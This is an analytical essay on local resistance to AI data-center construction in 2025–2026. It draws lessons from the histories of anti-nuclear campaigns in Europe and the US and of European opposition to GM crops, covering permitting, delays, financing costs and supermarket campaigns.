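# What past movements against nuclear power, GM crops, dams and mines suggest about public resistance to the AI buildout

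## What is being built, and what would count as stopping it?

The AI buildout is the construction of the data centers, power supply and machines that companies need to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A hyperscale data center usually draws from tens of megawatts (MW) to more than a gigawatt (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, needs the largest sites.

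In 2025 and 2026, residents in many places organized against proposed data centers. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the data center as a proxy for AI. Because it is the most visible part of AI, people who worry about AI and their jobs raise those worries at land-use hearings. By a count that Brookings cites, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. The record of earlier movements against nuclear power, genetically modified crops, dams and mines is the obvious place to look for what might happen next. That record is easy to misread, though, because people tend to confuse stopping a project with slowing the technology.

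Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) together expected capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the total without SpaceX at more than $720 billion, nearly three times what the other four spent two years earlier.

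Electricity use is rising more slowly than spending, but from a high base. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Its newer projection, which Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. A large, one-gigawatt reactor running nonstop produces just under nine terawatt-hours a year, so the increase would equal the output of nearly sixty such reactors.

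### From land option to construction

A data center project begins when a broker or developer finds a site, checks roughly whether power is available, and takes an option on the land, which is the right to buy it at an agreed price within a set time. The broker may then offer the site to several data center companies, as the industry blogger peterjwicks explains in *data center development*. An option costs far less than the land, so a company can hold options on several sites and build on one.

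Talks with officials come next, usually in private. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Data Centers* (2025) advises clients to approach officials well before applying, because projects "can live or die at this very early stage." Officials often sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before these talks. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The Star Tribune counted eight cities and two counties in Minnesota that had signed NDAs.

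Wes Cummins, who runs the developer Applied Digital, defended the secrecy to NPR. He said that a listed company's plan for a new campus is market-sensitive information, and that an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules, but he conceded that the practice "just feels sneaky to people." Kenny Havard, president of West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana, declined to use NDAs, and a $10 billion data center is being built there anyway. This is only one case, but it suggests that secrecy is less necessary than some developers and state officials claim. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments.

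The public normally gets a say at the land-use stage, when planners check whether the zoning code allows a data center on the site. If it does not, the developer may need a rezoning, a finding that the project fits the locality's long-term plan, or a conditional use permit, which allows a use on stated terms (*Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the contractors' association AGC). If the code already allows the use, there may be no vote to contest. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) suggests that in some cases it may be wise for developers to get routine "over the counter" permits and let the appeal periods run out before making a project public.

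Before construction starts, the developer needs further permits, often from several jurisdictions, and applies for a grid connection. Rob Laudati of the infrastructure firm Render Networks told ITPro, for *The biggest hurdles for data center construction*, that permitting is the main bottleneck on almost every project. The load study, which checks whether the grid can meet the new demand safely, runs alongside the permits, according to *Building a Datacenter Part I* by the investment blog cruciblecapital. The wait for a connection can be long. In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, storage and large users of power.

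In Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, these steps happened in an order that left residents little to decide. State officials signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in December 2024. Members of the local development board signed theirs in January 2026, and on April 23 the board approved the deal in a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the deal in May, and an angry town hall followed in June. By late August, Michigan Public reported, earthmovers were clearing ground for a $3.6 billion campus that will draw 300 MW in its first phase and could begin operating in mid-2027.

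A permit gives a developer rights under the rules in force on the day it is issued, as Miklian (2026) notes in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a study of 2,191 projects. A later restriction can therefore fail to cover the project that prompted it. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days, but two projects already in permitting continued under the old rules.

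### A scale of outcomes

"Stopped" can mean at least seven things. The table below extends a shorter scale that Miklian uses.

| Outcome | What happens | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed terms | Officials approve the project with new conditions, for example on noise or water | The conditions, set against the original application |
| Delay | The project reaches a milestone later than it otherwise would | Dated milestones, and a comparison with similar projects |
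| Cancellation | The developer abandons the site | Several years of follow-up |
| Displacement | The developer builds the same capacity somewhere else | The developer's later proposals |
| Moratorium | A government halts new approvals for a limited time | The text of the rule: dates, area and exemptions |
| Lasting ban | A government forbids data centers with no end date | The law, and its survival in court and in the state legislature |
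| Lower total construction | A country, or the world, ends up with less capacity | Total capacity, against an estimate of the total without opposition |

Changed terms, delay, cancellation and relocation are outcomes for a single project, while a drop in total construction is an outcome for the technology as a whole. Moratoriums and bans don't fit neatly into either category, because a rule may cover many future projects or none. A state can also undo a local rule through preemption, which removes local authority over the matter.

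The categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Google's proposed data center in Luxembourg stayed suspended for years while the company kept its land options, so an observer at the time could not have known whether to record a delay or a cancellation. The scale also doesn't rank outcomes by how much anyone wanted them. Miklian points out that some residents want a project gone, some want time to study it and some want a better deal. A six-month pause gives residents who want time to study the project everything they asked for, but it doesn't permanently stop the project for those who want it gone.

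A made-up example shows how much results at the two levels can differ. A company wants 1,000 MW of new capacity in a region and proposes five sites of 200 MW in five counties. Residents organize in all five and win every vote. The company lets its options on the sites lapse, builds three sites of 300 MW in counties that want the tax revenue, and adds 100 MW to a campus it already owns. The campaigners can truthfully report five wins, no losses and 1,000 MW blocked, but the region still gets 1,000 MW, perhaps a year late.

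Now suppose the company has a fixed budget of $10 billion, that capacity at the original sites would have cost $10 million per megawatt, and that the replacements cost 10% more. The budget now buys about 909 MW, so the same five victories cut the total by 9%. The effect on the total therefore depends on how many willing places remain outside the five counties, how much more expensive they are, and how long the move takes.

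Officials who want the investment therefore have reason to fear a developer's threat to build elsewhere, but residents who want no data center get their wish if the developer leaves. Miklian thinks the threat has lost some of its force for this reason. If the developer does build elsewhere, though, the technology is only delayed and made more expensive.

### Why a campaign's effect is hard to measure

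A campaign had an effect if things would have turned out differently without it. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the field, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) write that to credit a campaign with changing what a government did, one has to show that the result would not have appeared without the movement or something it did. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers approximate it with comparisons.

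The apparent effect of county restrictions on data center construction depends heavily on which projects are compared. Miklian looked at 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 16% of them, against 47% of 788 other projects. But 86 of the 110 were announced in 2026, so they had had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compared projects from the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8, with a 95% interval from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more.

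The order of events also makes it hard to tell whether restrictions caused cancellations. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. In ten cases the developer pulled out before the county acted, and in only eight did the restriction clearly come first. In the other six, both happened in the same month, so their order is unknown. A restriction cannot have caused a cancellation that came before it, although a developer may well quit because it expects a hostile vote. Financing or grid problems may also have ended some of these projects before any county acted.

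Counting blocked projects can overstate the effect of opposition, because some were never likely to be built. The IEA expects part of the current pipeline to go unbuilt anyway, and a list of defeated proposals will include some of those projects. The count can also understate the effect, which is harder to detect, because a company that avoids a hostile county altogether leaves no cancelled project to count.

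Attention to famous wins distorts the older evidence, and a reader who knows only the celebrated movements will expect too much from an ordinary one. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, observed that scholars had studied how movements arise far more than what they achieve. Amenta and colleagues found that research on outcomes had since grown, but unevenly. They collected 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009, covering 54 cases. All but four cases showed at least one positive link between a movement and a political result, but 31 of the 54 concerned five of the largest American movement families. Three of the 24 analyses of labor, Black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements.

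Finally, protest tends to coincide with other obstacles to construction. The IEA lists community pushback as a limit on data centers alongside slow grid connections, shortages of memory chips and electrical equipment, and dependence on capital markets. If construction falls short of plans, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed. Historians of nuclear power have the same difficulty separating the effects of protest, rising costs and reactor accidents.

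Comparing similar places helps with this, and so does tracing how a decision was made. For tracing, Amenta and colleagues ask for evidence that a movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that decided it, or the speed or manner in which officials carried it out. Such evidence can come from minutes, memoirs and testimony, but not from the mere fact that a cancellation followed a march.

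### How protest gets results

A movement seems to need large numbers of supporters to have influence, but the skills and slogans that attract supporters can be useless, or even harmful, when it has to persuade a committee. Early research overlooked this difference and assumed that whatever helps a movement gather supporters also helps it win.

A campaign's frame is its account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what would fix it. The Townsend Plan, an American pension movement of the 1930s, called for $200 a month for the elderly and quickly gained almost a million members. Opponents then used the $200 figure to turn the public against the movement's own bill, which offered much less.

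Political mediation is the idea that protest works through officials who have their own reasons to respond. A council member who fears losing a seat, or a regulator who already wanted tighter rules, turns public anger into a decision. Without such an official, the anger may change nothing. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In 47 of the review's 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on something else, most often which party held power.

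Scholars use the term political opportunity structure for how open a political system is to challengers and how able it is to carry out its decisions. Early versions of the theory held that movements gain most in states that are both open and capable. Amenta and colleagues report the main criticism, that a movement's influence varies over time within one country and a government's capacity varies by issue, so a single label for a whole country explains little. One source of variation over time is trigger events, which are accidents, scandals or symbolic moments that quickly change opinion or bring people into a campaign. They can also put an issue before officials who had ignored it.

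A veto point is a body whose refusal can stop a project, such as a council, court, regulator, lender or retailer. Veto points help a project's opponents, who need only one refusal, while the developer needs every approval. They work against opponents who want a national limit on the technology, because those opponents must get a bill past every committee, chamber and court. For far-reaching change in the United States, Amenta and colleagues think a movement probably needs a favorable party in power, an issue already on the agenda, strong organization, credible claims and a believable electoral threat, all at once. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda, seem to require few of these. They also find that movements have the most trouble with policies where a great deal of money or power is at stake, as it is in the AI buildout.

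## Did protest or cost end the expansion of nuclear power?

In the early 1970s most Western governments expected nuclear reactors to supply a large share of their electricity by the late 1980s. France and Belgium exceeded their plans, while Denmark built nothing. The countries that fell short had protest movements, but they also had rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand, and in 1979 the United States had a reactor accident. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

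Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compared the share of electricity that eight European countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they had reached by 1988. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covered 18 industrial democracies and measured the percentage of intended reactors that each country dropped or shut down before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. This measure excludes reactors that ran for a while and closed for purely technical or economic reasons.

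| Country | Nuclear share planned in 1974 | Share reached in 1988 | Intended reactors dropped or shut before Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 0% |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | 0% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 60% |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | 25% |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | 100% |

A shortfall against plans is a poor measure of the effect of protest. Britain reached less than half of its planned nuclear share although its anti-nuclear movement was very weak. Koopmans and Duyvendak accept the political scientist Wolfgang Rüdig's view that the British delays came from trouble inside the industry and had little to do with opponents. The size of a shortfall also depends on which plan or forecast it is measured against. In the figures Kolb collected, American capacity was 57% below a 1974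 forecast but only 13% below one from 1982, probably because the later forecasters had already allowed for opposition and slower demand.

### Open and closed states

The best-known explanation for the differences between countries is Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements in these countries had similar aims and faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so the political systems were a likely reason for any differences in their results.

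Kitschelt described each system's political opportunity structure by how open it was to challengers and how well it could carry out decisions. Openness depends partly on the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the government. Capacity depends on how centralized the state is, how much it controls industry and finance, and how far courts can interfere. He expected opponents to work through hearings, lobbying and elections in an open system and to turn to confrontation in a closed one. A capable state can adopt a new policy or push through the old one, while policy tends to stall in a less capable state.

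| Country | Open to challengers? | Able to carry out policy? | Expected result | Average delay per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Real change of policy | 17.2 months |
| France | No | Yes | Little change, and only from the top | 15.9 months |
| United States | Yes | No | New rights to take part, then stalemate | 73.7 months |
| West Germany | No | No | Few concessions, then stalemate | 42.2 months |

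The delays are for plants that utilities originally planned to finish between 1976 and 1980. By 1984 the average delay had grown to 86 months in the United States, 56 in West Germany and 26 in Sweden, and had stayed at 16 in France. This fits the prediction about capacity well, since delays were much shorter in the two capable states, Sweden and France. It is weaker evidence about the effect of protest, because a utility that no longer needs the power also has reason to build slowly, and an average delay does not separate the two causes.

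Researchers also disagree about which countries were open to challengers. Kolb scored each country's institutions on six features, including federalism, referendums and judicial review. West Germany and the United States both got 8 points, Sweden 2 and France 1. By this measure, West Germany is among the most open countries and Sweden among the most closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's view. Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* separates formal institutions from the habits of the authorities, which could reconcile the two views. West Germany's federalism and strong courts gave opponents many ways to intervene, but its officials had a tradition of excluding and repressing challengers. Rucht (1990), in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, also compared three of the four countries and judged the concept of political opportunity structure too simple to explain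 the variety of movements and tactics.

Kriesi adds that a fragmented state, with its many veto points, helps movements that want to prevent something more than those that want a new policy. Kolb's statistics partly support this. Across the 18 countries, disagreement within the political elite correlated most strongly with dropped reactors, with a rank correlation of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three other factors had similar correlations: whether the movement only had to keep nuclear power out of a country that had none (0.60), how small the population was (0.58) and how hostile the public was to nuclear power (0.57). The correlation for the movement's strength was only 0.34, too low to rule out chance with so few countries. Open institutions showed almost no correlation (0.11) until Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no reactors when their movements began.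 Among the other 14, the link with population faded, but the correlation for open institutions rose to 0.51. Kolb's explanation is that a government that has already spent heavily on reactors will rarely give them up, so opponents need veto points to obstruct the program.

These numbers call for some caution because Kolb personally scored the strength of each movement and the depth of elite conflict, using accounts by scholars who already knew the outcome. The measure of success also counts a planned reactor as prevented whether protest or cost stopped it.

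### What the campaigns did

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in southwest Germany near the French border. Police cleared them out, but within days several thousand people retook the site and held it for most of the year. In March an administrative court in Freiburg withdrew the order that allowed work to continue during the lawsuits, because it did not believe a pause would cause an electricity shortage. The occupation ended when the builder, the state government and the protesters informally agreed on a moratorium, and the plant was never built.

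Wyhl was a regional fight, and the parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 federal election. This changed a few weeks later at Brokdorf, in the north, where the builder moved in equipment overnight before officials had published the permit. Thousands marched on the site and fought the police. According to Kolb, state branches of the governing Social Democrats and Liberals then turned against nuclear power, many members of both parties backed a moratorium, and the government made new plants conditional on a workable plan for the waste. West Germany issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982.

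French opponents had started earlier, and French activists had joined the occupation at Wyhl. About 15,000 people rallied against a planned plant in 1971. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people came to Malville, the site of an experimental fast-breeder reactor, and one demonstrator died in a battle with police. The movement never fully recovered, and the government did not change course. The major parties supported nuclear power, and France had no atomic energy law that would have let judges rule on safety, so opponents could sue only over procedural errors. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* (Resources) likewise contrasts France with Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, where opponents could delay construction through official channels.

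Opponents in France did win one famous local victory. In 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where residents had resisted for years. But the national program shrank only slightly, and Kolb attributes that reduction to an expected surplus of power.

In Austria, by contrast, a vote on one plant decided the matter for the whole country. The government had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf on the Danube and called a referendum on starting it, which it expected to win. On November 5, 1978, 50.47% voted no, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The leaders of the conservative opposition had argued for a no, although their party took no official side, and Kolb thinks the movement would very likely have lost without them. Austrian opponents were not especially strong, but they won because the question went to a popular vote and because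 one of the two big parties was willing to embarrass the other.

In the United States, more parties influenced the outcome. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition committed to nonviolence, occupied the building site in the spring of 1977, and police arrested more than 1,400 people. Construction continued. A quieter dispute over financing probably did the project more harm. The utility wanted to charge customers for the plant while it was still under construction. The charge became a main issue in the 1978 election for governor, and the winner signed a law against it, so the utility had to borrow the money instead. It cancelled the second of its two reactors in 1984 and went bankrupt in 1988. The first reactor, which still runs today, was ready in 1986, but Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation, and the reactor did not get its full license until 1990.

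The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island never sold any electricity. In 1983 the county legislature decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed it. The federal government's power to overrule the county did not help the utility, because an evacuation would have needed the county's police and buses. The federal regulator licensed the plant in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to give it up to the state for one dollar in return for higher rates. Customers spent decades paying for the plant, which cost about $6 billion.

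Courts rarely stopped a reactor permanently. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a license to build or run one. Kolb describes one later exception, Mülheim-Kärlich in Germany, which operated only briefly before a long series of lawsuits closed it for good in 1998. Lawsuits mostly caused delays. They also made German officials so afraid of losing in court that they tried to answer every conceivable safety objection before issuing a permit, which lengthened the process even for plants that nobody had sued over.

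Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that opponents' victories mostly shaped public opinion, rather than the reverse. In 1978 opponents outnumbered supporters by 2 points in France, while supporters led by 24 in Italy and 3 in Denmark. By 1987 supporters led by 3 in France, while opponents led by 46 in Italy and 49 in Denmark. They argue that people stop treating something as a problem when they see no chance of changing it. However, Chernobyl happened between the two surveys, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Danish history also suggests that opinion came first there, since the prime minister dropped nuclear power from the energy plan after learning from polls in August 1976 how unpopular it was.

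Chernobyl also shows that a major accident does not reliably trigger protest. In the months afterward, protest surged in West Germany, where a large campaign against a reprocessing plant was already under way. It rose somewhat in Switzerland, little in France and not visibly in the Netherlands. The Dutch government, facing an election, had quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, so there was little left to protest against.

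### Why American utilities stopped ordering

American reactor orders collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 over the next four years, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. They had already cancelled roughly 40 orders by March 28, 1979, when one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident cannot explain the drop in orders or those earlier cancellations. It did hurt the plants then under construction, because the regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and demanded design changes to plants that were already partly built.

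Mass protest also came too late to explain the fall in orders. The Clamshell Alliance formed in 1976, when orders had already fallen by nine-tenths. But opponents had already been active in hearings and courts. In 1971, residents near a planned plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a federal court ruling that forced the regulator to review the environmental effects of every reactor, which delayed licensing across the country. If opponents contributed to the collapse in orders in 1975, they did so through lawsuits like this one.

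Slower growth in demand is the simplest explanation for the end of nuclear expansion. Before the oil crisis of 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, and utilities planned for that to continue. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at that rate, but grows by only about a third at 3%, which is closer to the growth rate after 1973. A utility would then need roughly a third of the new capacity it had planned. This would have caused many cancellations even without protests, and utilities cancelled coal plants too.

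It does not explain why the surviving plants cost so much. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs rose by about 23% with each later starting year. The 51 American reactors still unfinished at the time of the accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs were therefore already rising steeply before the accident, and some plants became far more expensive after it.

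Stricter regulation was one cause. Kolb cites a 1981 finding by the analyst Charles Komanoff that tougher standards in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. Kolb partly credits opponents of nuclear power for those standards. This is plausible, but regulators were also learning from the first large reactors and would have tightened some rules anyway.

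Bad management also raised costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down five decades of American construction costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, such as supervising labor, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. On recent projects, labor productivity has been as low as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. MIT News pointed out in its report on the study that later plants of an existing design cost more than the first, when experience should have made them cheaper.

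Recent projects offer a rough test, because they also ran late and over budget but faced no mass movement. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, ordered in 2008, started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of two similar reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. France, where protest had failed, took 17 years to connect a single reactor at Flamanville to the grid. Nuclear projects can evidently go far over budget without mass protest, although some of the rules they are built under go back to the fights of the 1970s.

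### What a delay costs

Opponents did not have to win a case to hurt a project, because a utility pays interest on everything it has spent until the plant earns money. Suppose it spends the same amount at the end of each year for T years, at interest rate r. The money from the last year carries no interest, the money from the year before carries one year's interest, and so on back to the first year, which carries T − 1 years' worth. Adding these up and dividing by the amount spent gives the factor by which interest multiplies the cost:

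((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

At 10% interest, financing multiplies the cost of construction by about 1.29 over six years and 1.78 over twelve. Doubling the construction time therefore adds nearly 40% to the total cost, even if the builders use no more concrete or labor.

| Interest rate | Factor for 6 years | Factor for 12 years | Added by doubling the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.08 | 1.18 | 10% |
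| 5% | 1.13 | 1.33 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.29 | 1.78 | 39% |
| 15% | 1.46 | 2.42 | 66% |

Six extra years is realistic, since Kitschelt's average delay for the American plants was 73.7 months. The interest rate matters just as much. American utilities were paying well over 10% on new bonds by 1981, so a year's delay caused by opponents did far more financial damage then than in the 1960s. Part of that added damage is only nominal. If prices rise by 7% a year, a 10% loan really costs about 3%, and the extra burden of the longer schedule falls to about a tenth. But a utility still has to pay the full 10%, and if regulators will not let it charge customers before the plant opens, it can run out of cash long before inflation makes the debt easier to repay.

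Delay adds most to a plant's cost when it comes after construction, because interest then accrues on the whole sum. Suppose a plant takes six years to build and then stands idle for four, which is roughly what happened at Seabrook after 1986. At 10% interest, its final cost is about 1.88 times the construction cost (1.29 for the building years × 1.1⁴ for the idle years). That multiple is higher than for a plant built at an even pace over twelve years, although the idle plant is ready to run two years sooner.

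This mechanism is at the center of the dispute over Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus's data. Their figures are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest to pay. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs rose much more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and in some periods fell, and they concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that leaving out interest makes the figures a poor guide to real costs, and that the study chose its data selectively, for instance by ignoring problems with the French numbers. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) answered that the critics were confusing different things, such as the trend in what plants cost and the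 gap between an estimate and the final bill.

Koomey and colleagues' point about interest matters most for the question of protest, because delays directly increase interest and the largest collection of nuclear costs leaves it out. The collection therefore cannot show how much opponents cost the industry. But American overnight costs, which exclude interest, still rose sharply, so longer waits for the same plant cannot fully explain the increase.

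A German estimate attributed much more of the cost to delays. According to Kolb, a 1981 article in the industry magazine *Atomwirtschaft* put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and at 6.1 without the delays from court orders and changing safety rules. The industry had reason to blame the courts, and the estimated effect of the delays is probably too high. Kolb's broader reply to the economic explanation is harder to dismiss. Utilities did abandon reactors because they were no longer economic, but some of the costs were the result of politics.

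On this evidence, money and weak demand ended new orders in the United States, while opponents made the last generation of plants more expensive and put an end to a few of them. In Austria and Denmark, voters and politicians rejected nuclear power before cost could decide the matter. West Germany falls between these cases. Opponents there won a five-year gap in licensing, which coincided with falling forecasts of demand, and by the time licensing resumed, utilities wanted only three more reactors.

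### How long the exits lasted

Germany took more than twenty years to leave nuclear power. The Greens, a party that had grown partly out of the protests of the 1970s, passed the phase-out law in 2002 in coalition with the Social Democrats. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the plants in 2010 but reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last three reactors shut down on April 15, 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but the owners have been dismantling the plants, and in October 2025 they blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

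Several other countries have since moved back towards nuclear power. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal a 2003 phase-out law. Sweden, which once resolved to close all its reactors by 2010, now offers state loans for new ones. The Swiss government proposed in August 2025 to lift the ban on new plants that voters had approved in 2017. Italy's cabinet has backed a bill to bring back nuclear power after two referendums against it. In Japan, the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026, its first restart since the accident. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, almost three-quarters of voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

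The American restarts are different because the plants had closed for lack of money, not because of protest. Palisades in Michigan shut in 2022, and in August 2025 the federal regulator cleared it to operate again, a first for a plant that had begun decommissioning. The surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, is due to restart under a contract to supply Microsoft's data centers.

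Repealing a ban does not by itself get reactors built. Belgium's new policy has so far kept two old plants open for another ten years but has not produced any new ones. Forty years of low construction also dispersed the engineers and suppliers that a new program would need, so the earlier opposition may still be having an effect even where the law has changed.

Exits from nuclear power have been most durable in countries that never came to depend on it. Denmark said in 2025 that it would study whether to lift its ban, but it has no closed plant to reopen and no nuclear industry to lobby for a new one. Austria built a plant at Zwentendorf but never started it, and the owner has used it to train engineers from other countries' reactors.

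## Why did genetically modified crops stall in Europe but not in the United States?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. Most European farmers never started, so opponents in Europe had the advantage of resisting a technology that nobody there depended on yet, as did the Danes and Austrians who kept out nuclear power.

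The United States still grows GM crops on more than a thousand times as much land as the European Union (EU). Estimates of the American area in 2024 run from 75.4 million hectares, in Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025), to 79.9 million, from ISAAA (2026), a nonprofit that promotes biotech crops. The French food safety agency Anses puts the EU area at 70,317 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain. In 2026 American farmers planted GM varieties on 92% of their corn acres and weedkiller-resistant ones on 95% of their soybean acres, according to USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026).

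Protest explains only part of the gap. European farmers grow little soy or cotton, which make up much of the US area planted with GM crops. The one GM crop they may plant is an insect-resistant maize called MON810. Guerrero (2025) explains in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US government report on Spain, that MON810 pays off only where a caterpillar called the corn borer is a serious pest. Guerrero also calls MON810 obsolete. Seed companies have newer varieties but, for political reasons, cannot sell them to European farmers.

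### From indifference to national bans

Activists had criticized genetic engineering for about twenty years before most Europeans noticed it. Rachel Schurman and William Munro point out in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006) that the movement began in the United States, although it is commonly believed to have grown out of European food culture. In the mid-1980s most of the European public did not know what the technology was. Shoppers were not hostile at first. Two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato purée in February 1996, and it sold well at a lower price than ordinary purée.

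A series of events in 1996 and 1997 then triggered more press coverage of GM food, and more negative coverage. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year ships brought the first American GM soybeans to European ports, mixed with ordinary ones, so buyers could not choose between them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Mad cow disease made official assurances about food hard to believe, and Dolly put laboratory biology on the front pages, though neither had anything to do with GM crops.

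The European Commission, the EU's executive, commissioned surveys on whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows how the share of people who agreed changed, leaving out those with no opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 10% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 16% |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Italy | 51% | 42% | 24% |
| Denmark | 33% | 33% | 32% |
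| Austria | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 53% | 30% |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 35% |

Support fell by more than half in Greece and by about a third in France and Luxembourg in three years. But the trigger events cannot explain opposition in Denmark or Austria, where support was already low in 1996 and did not fall. The first survey also took place in autumn 1996, after the mad cow announcement, so it is not a clean baseline.

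Austria acted first, banning a GM maize in February 1997 under an EU safeguard clause that let a country temporarily ban an approved product if it had evidence of a risk, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*. Two months later, more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. By January 2004 there were nine such bans in six countries. The EU's scientific committee examined all nine and found that the evidence did not justify any of them, according to a Commission memo in Times Higher Education, *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004). The bans stayed in place anyway. The EU's senior environment official had told Reuters in December 1999 that legal action against countries like Austria was unlikely in the near future (Mann, 1999), and suing them would have been unpopular because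 public suspicion was rising.

### How supermarkets closed a market

In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Friends of the Earth and other groups used leaflets and media campaigns to press its competitors to do the same. By the spring of 1999 the other big British chains and large manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé had followed, though no law required any of these companies to act.

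The best-known explanation is from Schurman and Munro, in their book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, which they introduced in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), and in *Targeting capital*, a comparison of Britain and the United States. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries. Much of what they sold carried the chain's own name, so the chain chose the recipe and took the blame if customers disliked it. The chains competed on quality and trust as well as price, and mad cow disease had just damaged trust in food. Activists therefore needed only one chain to see an advantage in rejecting GM ingredients first, after which the others had something to lose by waiting. They did not have to persuade millions of shoppers or a majority in Parliament. Schurman argues more generally, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, that the industry's structure was a primary reason for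 the European movement's success.

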